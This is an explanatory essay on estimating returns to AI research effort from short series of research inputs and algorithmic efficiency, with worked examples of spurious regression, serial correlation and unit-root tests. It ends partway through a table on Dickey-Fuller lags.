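# Spurious regression and serial correlation in short series on AI research inputs and algorithmic efficiency

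## What is being estimated, and from what data

An idea production function is an equation that links research effort to the speed at which a technology improves. Economists have fitted such equations to crop yields, computer chips, medicine and whole economies, and more recently to software. For AI, the two quantities are research input $I$, the effort put into AI research in a period, and algorithmic efficiency $A$, the inverse of the computation ("compute") needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a result that took 100 units of compute last year takes 25 this year, $A$ has quadrupled.

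AI research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both risen steeply for about a decade, so a line drawn through them can fit closely, but it is hard to learn anything from that fit.

### The law of motion

Most of this work uses an equation from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to fit it, write the Jones law of motion as

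$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the proportional growth rate of efficiency, and $\theta$ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how strongly research input raises that growth rate at a given moment. Doubling the input doubles the growth rate if $\lambda = 1$ but raises it by only 41% if $\lambda = 0.5$, perhaps because researchers hinder one another. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder further gains become as $A$ rises. With $\beta = 0.5$, doubling $A$ cuts the growth rate by 29% if input stays the same.

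The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is the returns to research effort. After $A$ doubles, keeping efficiency growing at the same rate takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much input. That is 41% more input at $r = 2$ and four times as much at $r = 0.5$.

The value 1 matters because it separates accelerating from slowing progress if AI systems take over the research. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, works through the simplest case, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute $c$, so that research input is $I = cA$. Substituting this into the law of motion gives a growth rate of $\theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}$. If $r$ exceeds 1, the exponent on $A$ is positive, each gain in efficiency speeds up the next, and in the model $A$ goes to infinity in finite time. If $r$ is below 1, each gain slows the next. If $r$ is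 exactly 1, growth stays exponential.

This argument has two problems apart from any statistical ones. It treats thinking as the only input, so it overstates the case for acceleration if progress also depends on experiments that better software does not make cheaper. Also, $A$ is the efficiency of *running* AI systems, while most of the available series measure the efficiency of *training* them.

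### Growth rates and their ratio

From here on, a growth rate is the change in a quantity's natural logarithm over a year. A quantity that doubles each year grows at 0.69, one that triples at 1.10, and one that rises tenfold at 2.30. These rates add across years, so two years of tripling give 2.20, the logarithm of 9. Dividing 0.69 by the rate gives the doubling time in years. The symbols $x$ and $y$ denote the logarithms of $I$ and $A$, and each follows a straight line over time when its growth rate is constant.

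On a balanced growth path, a stretch of time in which $A$ and $I$ each grow at a constant rate, $r$ follows from those two rates alone. Call them $g_A$ and $g_I$. Take logarithms of the law of motion, differentiate with respect to time, and set the left side to zero because $g_A$ is constant:

$$\ln g_A = \ln\theta - \beta \ln A + \lambda \ln I$$

$$\frac{d \ln g_A}{dt} = -\beta g_A + \lambda g_I$$

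$$0 = -\beta g_A + \lambda g_I \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{g_A}{g_I} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = r$$

The growth-ratio estimate divides one average growth rate by the other. It is popular because it needs almost no data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it to put $r$ at about 1.

The middle line also gives the error when the path is not balanced. Rearranging it yields $g_A/g_I = r - (d\ln g_A/dt)/(\beta g_I)$, so the ratio is below $r$ when progress is speeding up and above $r$ when it is slowing.

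Progress may well be speeding up now. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic improves its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of it. Staff counts omit this assistance, so the usual measures of research input $I$ now grow too slowly. This biases the ratio upward, in the opposite direction to the bias from acceleration. Outsiders cannot tell which error is larger. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the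 evidence that METR found most informative.

### The efficiency series

Nobody observes $A$ directly. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) describes how researchers estimate it from each model's training compute (often itself an estimate), some measure of its capability, and its release date.

One method is to pick a capability level, collect the models that reach it, and measure how fast the training compute they needed falls over time. Each trend is fitted to only a handful of models, and the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that would be an efficiency gain of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million times.

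The alternative is to fit one statistical model to compute, capability and date together. An influential 2024 estimate for language models, which Ho worked on, did this by assuming that efficiency grows exponentially over time and is the same in every laboratory at any given date. Ho concedes that laboratories clearly differ, and reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that true growth could be up to nine times slower.

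Under the exponential assumption, the fit yields a single growth rate. A time series of ten yearly values of $y$ read off the fitted curve therefore lies exactly on a straight line and contains no more information than the slope.

The 2024 estimate of the slope is a tripling each year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times after an update to the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 to 50 times across three families of models, and about 9 times for frontier models. Ho's best guess in the 2026 essay is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. In natural logarithms that interval runs from 0.69 to 3.91, so the numerator alone leaves the growth-ratio estimate uncertain by a factor of more than five.

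$A$ may also not be a single number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compare an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, or 1.0 a year in logarithms, with their own experiments on small models. For a training run of $10^{16}$ arithmetic operations, which is tiny by current standards, the gain over the same decade could be only 20-fold, or 0.3 a year. At 2023 compute levels, 72% of the logarithmic gain they measured comes from switching from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer that current language models use. If this is right, part of the measured rise in $A$ came from larger training runs and not from a steady flow of new ideas. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a third rising series underlies the other two.

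### What stands in for research input

Authors are the easiest thing to count. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted everyone in the OpenAlex publication database who had written a paper tagged with both "computer vision" and "deep learning". They say that the results depend on this choice and that the data are too limited to justify it over another. A narrow count of a young field starts from a small base, so it can grow much faster than a broad one.

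Laboratory staff counts are a closer measure of the people who build frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database compiles public reports on developers near the frontier, including 51 staff counts and 14 records of compute spending for eleven companies. Most of the staff counts cover a whole company, including sales and support, but those for Google cover only its AI division. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts the annual growth factor for staff at 2 for OpenAI, 2.4 for Anthropic and 1.4 for Google DeepMind.

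Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute and infrastructure grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that money pays for serving customers, not research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. They found no usable public data on the compute that laboratories use to run AI models as research assistants, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

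Cunningham and colleagues combine the growth rates of staff and compute into one $g_I$, weighting each by its share of spending, though these shares are also mostly guesswork. With half the budget on staff growing at 0.69 and half on compute growing at 1.39, the combined input grows at 1.04.

| Series | Span | What exists | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, language models (Epoch AI) | about a decade | one fitted rate | 3× |
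| Efficiency at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2019–2026 | two end points | about 2.5× |
| Efficiency, computer vision (Erdil and colleagues) | 2012–2022 | one average rate | about 2.5× |
| Efficiency, Stockfish chess engine (Erdil and colleagues) | 2013–2024 | 255 points | 55% |
| Staff, frontier laboratories (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2023–2025 | a few counts per company | 2–3× |
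| Compute spending, Anthropic (Epoch AI) | 2023–2026 | a few records | 4× |

Stockfish is the exception because both of its series are public and frequent. The program is open-source, and its developers measure each new version's strength and log the number of test games behind it. Nothing comparable exists for language models, so a researcher who wants ten yearly pairs of $x$ and $y$ has to assemble them from scattered, incomplete sources. Even the 51 staff counts are not independent observations, since two counts for one company six months apart include most of the same employees.

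### Terms for series that rise

A series is stationary if its average, its spread and the link between neighbouring values stay the same over time. Neither $x$ nor $y$ is stationary, because both climb. How they climb matters, but ten points may not be enough to show it. The two series below are built from the same ten shocks, which average zero and have a standard deviation of about 0.2.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
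|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Series P | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Series Q | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 10.0 |

Series P is the year number plus that year's shock. It is trend-stationary, meaning it fluctuates around a fixed line and returns to it. Series Q is last year's value plus 1 plus this year's shock. It is a random walk with drift, so each shock is permanent. The two series look nearly the same on a graph, and a straight line accounts for more than 99% of the variation in each. If the shock in year 3 had been 1.3 instead of 0.3, only the year 3 value would change in P, while every value from year 3 onwards would be higher by 1 in Q. A forecast made in year 10 with the trend known would be expected to miss the year 20 value by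 about 0.2 in P and 0.6 in Q. If the series were logarithms of efficiency, these errors would be factors of 1.2 and 1.9.

Econometricians say that Q has a unit root. The name comes from the equation $u_t = \rho u_{t-1} + e_t$, where $u_t$ is the distance from trend and $e_t$ the new shock. With $\rho = 0.5$, a shock of 1 leaves 0.5 after a year, then 0.25, then 0.125. With $\rho = 1$, the unit root, it leaves 1 for ever. (Two series with unit roots can still stay close to each other, a case called cointegration.)

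Serial correlation is correlation between a series and its own earlier values. In the eight yearly errors 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.3, high values tend to follow high ones, and the correlation from one year to the next is 0.67. It drops to 0.07 if the same numbers come in the order 0.3, 0.1, −0.3, −0.2, 0.3, 0.2, −0.3, −0.1.

This affects the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. The average of ten independent yearly changes with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.063. If the changes came in identical pairs, only five would be independent and the correct standard error would be $0.2/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.089, but the usual formula would still give 0.063.

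### Two questions

Estimation has to establish whether research input affects efficiency at all (whether $\lambda$ is above zero in the law of motion) and, if it does, how large $r$ is. A growth-ratio estimate addresses only the size of $r$ and assumes that the effect exists. If efficiency tripled every year no matter how many people worked on it, $\lambda$ and $\beta$ would both be zero and $r$ would have no meaning. If laboratory staff also happened to double every year, the ratio would still be 1.10 divided by 0.69, a plausible-looking 1.6.

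Erdil and colleagues found something close to this in real data when they fitted a version of the law with random shocks to US productivity from 1948 to 2014, using estimates of the number of researchers as input. Assuming that $\lambda$ is positive, they estimated $r$ at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056, which looks precise. But when they tested whether $\lambda$ could be zero, the p-value was 0.13. If the number of researchers had no effect, an improvement in fit at least that large would still turn up about 13% of the time, so the 66 yearly observations could not establish that researchers mattered. The same test for the chess engine Stockfish gave a p-value of 0.004, which is much stronger evidence of an effect. Erdil and colleagues are still cautious about that result, because developers may run more tests when the engine looks easy to improve, in which case the prospect of progress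 would partly determine the amount of testing.

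## Run the regression in levels and see what it can show

The obvious thing to do with ten yearly values of $x$ and $y$ is to plot one against the other and fit a straight line. There is even a theoretical reason to do it. In logarithms, the law of motion rearranges to

$$y = \frac{\ln\theta - \ln g_A}{\beta} + r\,x$$

On a balanced growth path, $g_A$ is constant, so the first term is constant and the slope of the line is $r$. This is a levels regression with no time variable. It uses the values of the two series rather than their yearly changes.

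The ten-year example below is invented. Research input trends upward by 0.4 a year in logarithms (about 49%), and efficiency by 0.8 (a factor of about 2.2).

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ (log of research input) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| $y$ (log of efficiency) | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
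| $x$ minus its trend line | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $y$ minus its trend line | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The deviations in the last two rows are exactly uncorrelated. Multiplying them year by year gives three products of −0.02, three of 0.02 and four zeros, which sum to zero. Years with unusually high research input are no more likely than other years to have unusually high efficiency. The only connection between the two series in the data is that both rise.

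### A slope of 1.99

The average of $x$ is 1.7 and the average of $y$ is 3.8. The regression needs only three sums, taken over the ten years:

$$\sum(x-\bar x)^2 = 13.28 \qquad \sum(y-\bar y)^2 = 53.12 \qquad \sum(x-\bar x)(y-\bar y) = 26.40$$

The slope is $26.40/13.28 = 1.99$. The squared residuals add up to $53.12 - 26.40^2/13.28 = 0.638$, so R-squared, the share of the variation in $y$ that the line accounts for, is $1 - 0.638/53.12 = 0.988$.

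Dividing the residual sum of squares, 0.638, by 8 (ten observations minus two for the estimated slope and intercept) gives a residual variance of 0.080. The conventional formula then gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.080/13.28} = 0.078$ for the slope. The t-statistic, the slope divided by its standard error, is about 26. With ten observations, anything above 2.3 counts as significant at the 5% level.

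The regression in levels gives a 95% interval for $r$ of 1.81 to 2.17, far above 1. These data do not establish that research effort drives efficiency, or that progress would accelerate if AI systems took over the research, although the estimate appears to support both conclusions.

### Where the slope comes from

Write each series as a trend line plus a deviation, with $k$ for the year number and $T$ for the number of years. Constants drop out once the averages are subtracted, so

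$$x_k = g_I k + u_k \qquad y_k = g_A k + v_k$$

Let $S = \sum(k-\bar k)^2 = T(T^2-1)/12$, which is 82.5 for ten years. In the example the deviations are uncorrelated with time as well as with each other, and the slope is

$$b = \frac{g_I\, g_A\, S}{g_I^2 S + \sum u^2} = \frac{0.4 \times 0.8 \times 82.5}{0.16 \times 82.5 + 0.08} = \frac{26.40}{13.28}$$

The numerator comes entirely from the two trends. The slope is 1.99 rather than 2 only because of the 0.08 in the denominator. In general, the deviations also add terms to the numerator, but these grow much more slowly than $S$, which grows with the cube of $T$, so $b$ tends to $g_A/g_I$ as the series lengthen.

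That is the growth-ratio estimate. Dividing the two trend slopes gives 2.0, and dividing the total rise in $y$ by the total rise in $x$ gives 2.1. The regression gives nearly the same number, but adds a standard error that makes it look like a test of whether research matters.

The t-statistic has a similar explanation. The standard error is roughly $s/(g_I\sqrt{S})$, where $s$ is the typical size of a residual, so

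$$t \approx \frac{g_A\sqrt{S}}{s} = \frac{0.8 \times 9.08}{0.28} \approx 26$$

Only one of the three quantities on the right, $s$, depends on whether the series move together from year to year, and it has little effect when the trend is steep. Changing the data shows how small the effect is.

| Change to the ten-year example | Slope | t | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 26 | 0.988 |
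| Efficiency is below its line whenever input is above ($v = -2u$) | 1.98 | 18 | 0.976 |
| Efficiency lies exactly on its trend line ($v = 0$) | 1.99 | 36 | 0.994 |
| The year number takes the place of $x$ | 0.80 | 36 | 0.994 |
| A second decade with the same trends and deviations | 2.00 | 77 | 0.997 |

In the second row, every year of above-trend research input is a year of below-trend efficiency, yet the regression still gives a slope of nearly 2 with a t-statistic of 18. The third row is especially worrying for studies of AI, because some published efficiency series are fitted exponential curves. Smoothing away every real fluctuation in $y$ removes information but raises the t-statistic from 26 to 36. In the fourth row, the calendar year predicts efficiency better than research input does.

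The fit also cannot show which way any influence runs. Regressing $x$ on $y$ instead gives a slope of 0.50 and the same t-statistic and R-squared.

Hisamatsu (2007), in *Nonsense Regressions in Econometrics, I(1) with drift vs. Trend Stationary*, gives a formula for the fit of two unrelated trend-stationary series. In the present notation it is

$$1 - R^2 \approx \frac{12\left(\sigma_v^2 + (g_A/g_I)^2\sigma_u^2\right)}{g_A^2\,T^2}$$

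where $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the variances of the deviations. For the ten-year example these are 0.008 and 0.032, and the formula gives $1 - R^2 = 0.012$. So 0.988 is exactly the R-squared to expect from two unrelated series with these trends and this much noise.

### Unrelated series that wander

Shocks to research or to efficiency may also be permanent, so that each series is a random walk. Two random walks can look related even if neither drifts upward.

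The statistician Udny Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series*, compared the share of English marriages that the Church of England performed with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. The correlation is 0.95. By the usual formula, the odds against a chance correlation that high in 46 observations are many millions to one.

Yule's explanation starts with two smooth waves of the same length, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation is zero over a complete cycle. Over a short part of the cycle, each wave is nearly a straight line, rising or falling, so their correlation is close to 1 or −1. If the movements behind a series take a century, a decade of data covers only a short part of the cycle.

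Yule then tested the idea by shuffling playing cards and drawing numbered cartridge wads from a bag. Each experiment produced 600 correlations between unrelated series of ten observations, the same length as the ten-year example. The usual 5% cut-off for ten observations is a correlation of 0.63, so the middle column below is close to a false-alarm rate.

| Unrelated series of ten observations | Correlation beyond ±0.6 | Beyond ±0.9 |
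|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 6% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 32% | 3% |
| Series whose yearly changes are themselves serially correlated | 78% | 37% |

The percentages are rough because the experiments in the first and last rows reused the same blocks of ten numbers in many pairings. The last row is still worrying, because research budgets and staff numbers probably belong there. A laboratory that hires fast one year tends to hire fast the next. In the ten-year example, the yearly changes in $x$ have a serial correlation of 0.5.

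Yule thought that random walks make correlations less precise but that only series of the last kind tend to produce nonsense. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, showed that random walks often produce it too. They generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each with 50 observations, and regressed one of each pair on the other. A conventional test at the 5% level should have been significant for about five pairs, but it was significant for about 75.

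The average absolute t-statistic was 4.5, compared with 0.8 under the usual theory. The conventional standard error was therefore too small by a factor of 5.6, and Granger and Newbold concluded that the threshold for significance should be 11.2 instead of 2. The t-statistic of 26 in the ten-year example exceeds even this higher threshold, but that isn't reassuring, because 11.2 applies to 50 observations without drift and the example has two steep trends.

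Adding explanatory variables makes spurious results more likely. With five unrelated random walks as explanatory variables, Granger and Newbold found a relationship 96% of the time, and the average adjusted R-squared rose from 0.26 to 0.59. Regressing efficiency on staff, compute and spending together would run the same risk.

They also cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and one category of spending, from 1947 to 1962. Its adjusted R-squared was 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in yearly changes. They treated the very low Durbin-Watson statistic, which measures serial correlation in the residuals, as the warning sign in such regressions.

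A permutation test needs no standard errors, but it fails for the same reason as the t-test. It puts the values of $y$ in random order many times and counts how often the correlation is as high as the real one, and this shuffling destroys the serial correlation that makes the t-test fail. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) applies such a test to unrelated random walks to measure how badly it goes wrong. In the ten-year example, the true order gives a higher correlation than any of the other 3,628,799 possible orders, as it would for any two series that rise every year for ten years.

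### Why more data do not help

Phillips (1986) proved in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics* that in a regression between unrelated random walks, the t-statistic grows without limit as observations accumulate, whereas a false relationship ordinarily fades.

This happens because a random walk strays further the longer it runs. Its typical distance from its average grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so the sum $\sum(x-\bar x)^2$ grows like $T \times T = T^2$. The sum $\sum(x-\bar x)(y-\bar y)$ also grows like $T^2$, so the slope, which is the ratio of the two, does not converge to zero. The residuals also wander, so their variance grows like $T$. The conventional standard error therefore shrinks like $\sqrt{T/T^2} = 1/\sqrt{T}$ while the slope stays the same size, and the t-statistic, which is the slope divided by its standard error, grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

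In the simulations, the false-alarm rate rises with sample size. It is about 30% in Yule's samples of ten and about 75% in Granger and Newbold's samples of 50. Granger, Hyung and Jeon (1998), in *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series*, found rates of 90% with 500 observations and 98% with 10,000.

Sampling the same decade more often doesn't solve the problem either. If $x$ and $y$ are random walks, monthly values trace the same two paths as yearly ones in more detail. The slope and R-squared barely change, but with twelve times as many observations, the t-statistic rises by a factor of about $\sqrt{12}$, or 3.5.

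A milder version of the problem affects stationary series. Granger and colleagues generated unrelated series that return slowly to their average. At a serial correlation of 0.75, the conventional test was significant about 30% of the time, and at 0.9, it was significant about half the time. These rates were almost the same for 100 observations as for 10,000.

An older formula by the statistician Maurice Kendall points the same way. If two unrelated series have serial correlations $\phi$ and $\phi^*$, the variance of the correlation between them is approximately

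$$\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1+\phi\phi^*}{1-\phi\phi^*}$$

Since the average correlation is zero, its variance is also the expected R-squared. For 20 observations, this is 0.05 if there is no serial correlation. With serial correlations of 0.9, Granger and Newbold put it at 0.47, which is probably too high because their formula is an approximation for long series. Yule's random walks were even more persistent and only ten observations long, yet their average R-squared works out to about 0.26, which is still high for unrelated series.

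### Random walks with an upward drift

AI research inputs and efficiency both rise over time, so if they have unit roots, they are random walks with drift. In a long enough sample, the drift dominates the accumulated random shocks, and the slope again tends to the ratio of the two growth rates.

Whelan (2011), in *Spurious Regressions and Cointegration*, simulated pairs of unrelated series with drifts of 0.2 and 0.1 over 500 periods. The slopes averaged 2.0, the ratio of the drifts, and the t-statistics averaged 233. The slope's standard deviation across simulations was 0.26, but a t-statistic of 233 on a slope of 2 implies a standard error of less than 0.01, which is about 30 times too small. So when shocks are permanent, the levels regression greatly understates the uncertainty in the slope, even if the slope is used only to estimate the ratio of growth rates.

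Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària (2007), in *Spurious Regression and Trending Variables*, collect the known results on how fast the t-statistic between unrelated series grows with the sample size $T$. It grows like $\sqrt{T}$ for random walks without drift (Phillips), like $T$ for random walks with drift (Entorf, 1997) and like $T^{3/2}$ for trend-stationary series (Kim, Lee and Newbold, 2004). If the sample becomes four times as long, the t-statistic therefore roughly doubles, quadruples or rises eightfold, so the test is more misleading when the trend is steadier. If the trends change slope, the rate drops back to $\sqrt{T}$, even when the changes come at different dates in the two series.

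Their simulations include cases with only 25 observations. When they paired a trend-stationary series with a random walk with drift, the false-alarm rate at that length was 25%. That rate is little reassurance for the ten-year example, where the trends are much stronger relative to the noise. The simulated trend-stationary series rose by only 0.04 per period against noise with a standard deviation of 1, whereas each trend in the ten-year example rises every year by about 4.5 times the standard deviation of the deviations around it.

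According to Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària, the t-statistic stops growing with sample size if one of the two series is stationary, but the test can still mislead. When Hisamatsu regressed a stationary series with a serial correlation of 0.9 on an unrelated random walk with drift, the t-test was significant in 62% of samples of 50 observations. Efficiency *growth* might be such a series, so using growth as the dependent variable does not by itself solve the problem.

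Not everyone agrees that regressions between trending series should be called "spurious." Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària say in a footnote that cases with steady linear trends are not truly spurious, because the slope converges to a real quantity, the ratio of the trends. *Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009) reports a broader version of this argument that Phillips made in 1998. On this view, a regression of one trending series on another validly describes how the first behaved over the period, whether or not the two are connected.

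This seems right but incomplete. In the ten-year example, efficiency did rise by 2 logarithmic units for each unit of research input, and someone who expected both trends to continue could use the line to forecast one series from the other. But $r$ is supposed to measure how efficiency would respond if research input left its trend, as it would if AI systems took over the research, and the description doesn't show that.

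### Chance, trend and common cause

Discussions of spurious regression often run together three faults that have different remedies.

One cause of spurious correlation is chance. Two series wander, and over the sample years they happen to move in the same direction or in opposite ones. Without drift, a negative slope is as likely as a positive one, and another decade of data would probably give a quite different slope. Yule believed that the correlation between marriages and mortality was a fluke of this kind and would disappear in a long enough record.

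A shared trend, where each series rises steadily for its own reasons, can also produce a spurious relationship. In any decade in which the trends hold, the slope is predictably positive and close to the ratio of the growth rates, and a longer record makes it look more certain. The ten-year example has this fault built in. For AI, a shared trend is harder to rule out than chance, because research input and efficiency have both risen in almost every year on record. If the series are random walks with drift, both chance and trend affect the slope.

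The remaining problem is a third cause that drives both series. Yule dismissed as absurd the idea that the spread of scientific thinking had reduced both church weddings and deaths. A common cause is quite plausible in AI, because investment pays for both researchers and larger training runs. If Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues are right that much of the measured efficiency gain depends on the scale of training, more money would raise measured efficiency even if the additional researchers contributed nothing.

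A common cause, unlike a shared trend, can produce matching year-to-year deviations that remain after a researcher removes the trend. Suppose that in the ten-year example funding caused every deviation in research input and moved measured efficiency by twice as much in logarithms. All ten points would then lie exactly on the line $y = 2x + 0.4$, but hiring more researchers without the extra training runs would leave efficiency unchanged.

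## Find out what kind of trend the series have

To compare the year-to-year deviations of research input and efficiency, a researcher first has to remove the trend from each series, and the right method depends on the kind of trend. If the series are trend-stationary, adding the year to the regression is enough. If they are random walks with drift, the researcher has to difference them, which means using yearly changes instead of levels.

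The kind of trend also determines how precisely we can estimate a growth rate. In the ten-year example, a straight line fitted to $y$ gives efficiency growth of 0.80 a year with a standard error of 0.02. The average of the nine yearly changes gives 0.84 with a standard error of 0.065, about three times as large. The smaller standard error is right if each shock fades within the year, and the larger is right if shocks never fade.

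The gap is just as important in forecasts. If a series is a random walk with drift, and a forecaster estimates its growth from $m$ yearly changes with standard deviation $K$, the standard error of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead is

$$K\sqrt{\tau + \tau^2/m}$$

This formula comes from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which tested it on dozens of technologies. The term $\tau$ reflects new shocks adding up, and $\tau^2/m$ reflects the error in the estimated growth rate. For $y$ in the ten-year example, $K$ is 0.19 and $m$ is 9, so a forecast ten years ahead has a standard error of 0.89, or a factor of 2.4 in efficiency. If $y$ is trend-stationary, extending the fitted line by ten years gives a standard error of only 0.38, or a factor of 1.5.

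### The Dickey-Fuller test

The usual test for a unit root regresses the yearly change in a series $z$ on a constant, the year number and last year's level:

$$\Delta z_t = a + bt + \gamma z_{t-1} + e_t$$

If $z$ returns to a trend line, it tends to grow slowly after a year above the line and quickly after a year below it, which makes $\gamma$ negative. If $z$ has a unit root, its position doesn't help predict its next change, and $\gamma$ is zero. $\gamma$ equals $\rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is, as before, the share of a shock that survives a year. The regression needs the year number because without it there is no trend line for a steadily rising series to return to, and the test will nearly always favour a random walk.

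The test statistic is the estimate of $\gamma$ divided by its standard error, as in an ordinary t-test, but the ordinary critical values are wrong. A line fitted to a random walk runs through the middle of the data, so the walk seems to keep returning to the line, and the estimate of $\gamma$ is usually well below zero even when its true value is zero.

MacKinnon (2010), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, found the correct thresholds by simulating random walks of thirty different lengths and fitting a formula to the results. For a regression with $T$ observations, the 5% critical value is

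$$-3.410 - \frac{4.390}{T} - \frac{9.036}{T^2} - \frac{45.374}{T^3}$$

Ten yearly values give nine yearly changes, so $T = 9$ and the threshold is −4.07, compared with −1.94 for an ordinary one-sided t-test. The −4.07 is an extrapolation, because MacKinnon's shortest simulated series had 20 observations.

For the ten-year example, the statistic is −0.77 for $x$ and −1.57 for $y$, and neither is close to the threshold. This isn't evidence for a unit root, because with nine observations the statistic for a trend-stationary series would usually fail to reach the threshold too.

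Suppose that the effect of every shock to efficiency disappears within a year, so that $\gamma = -1$. With nine observations the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{7}$, or 0.38, and the t-statistic is about −2.6. Bias in the estimate lowers it to roughly −3.2, which is still not low enough to reject a unit root. The ten values of Series P from earlier are trend-stationary by construction, since they are a fixed line plus independent shocks, but the test does not detect this because their statistic is only −3.39.

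### The KPSS test

A researcher could also take trend-stationarity as the null hypothesis and look for evidence against it. *Testing the null hypothesis of stationarity* (Kwiatkowski, Phillips and colleagues, 1992) presents a test for this, known as KPSS.

It starts by fitting a straight line to the series and adding up the residuals as it goes, so that $S_k$ is the sum of the residuals up to year $k$. The statistic is

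$$\frac{\sum S_k^2}{T^2\,\hat\sigma^2}$$

where $T$ is now the full length of the series and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the residuals. Residuals that switch sign often cancel out, which keeps $S_k$ small. Those of a random walk stay on one side of the line for years, so the sums get large. Above 0.146, the test rejects trend-stationarity at the 5% level, though this threshold is for long series.

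For $x$ in the ten-year example, the running sums are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.20, the variance is 0.008, and the statistic is $0.20/(100 \times 0.008) = 0.25$. The table compares both tests on the two example series and on P and Q, the pair built earlier from the same ten shocks.

| Series | True type | Dickey-Fuller (rejects a unit root below −4.07) | KPSS (rejects trend-stationarity above 0.146) |
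|---|---|---|---|
| P | Trend-stationary | −3.39 | 0.07 |
| Q | Random walk with drift | −2.23 | 0.10 |
| $x$, research input | Unspecified | −0.77 | 0.25 |
| $y$, efficiency | Unspecified | −1.57 | 0.13 |

The test rejects only for $x$, and that rejection depends on the correction for serial correlation. If the residuals of a stationary series are serially correlated, $\hat\sigma^2$ has to allow for it. With the standard correction for one year of serial correlation, the statistic for $x$ falls to 0.154, and the test still barely rejects. With a correction for two years, the statistic is 0.136, and the test no longer rejects. Ten observations are too few to tell which correction is right.

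For P, Q and $y$, the Dickey-Fuller test doesn't reject a unit root and the KPSS test doesn't reject trend-stationarity, so the data are compatible with both kinds of trend. Treating each non-rejection as proof of the null hypothesis would lead to contradictory conclusions, because a series can't both have a unit root and be trend-stationary.

Running both tests is still worthwhile in longer samples. *Unit-Root Tests and the Burden of Proof* (Amano and van Norden, 1992) found in simulations that using KPSS alongside a standard unit-root test could make wrong conclusions less frequent.

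### What a lag costs

The Dickey-Fuller critical values assume that the errors $e_t$ are independent from year to year. If they aren't, the standard remedy is to add earlier yearly changes, $\Delta z_{t-1}$, $\Delta z_{t-2}$ and so on, to the regression until the remaining errors look independent. Each of these lags uses up an observation at the start of the series and also adds a coefficient, so it costs two degrees of freedom. The results for $y$ are:

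| Lags | Observations | Coefficients | Degrees of freedom | Standard error of $\gamma$ | Test statistic | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0.37 | −1.57 | −4.07 |
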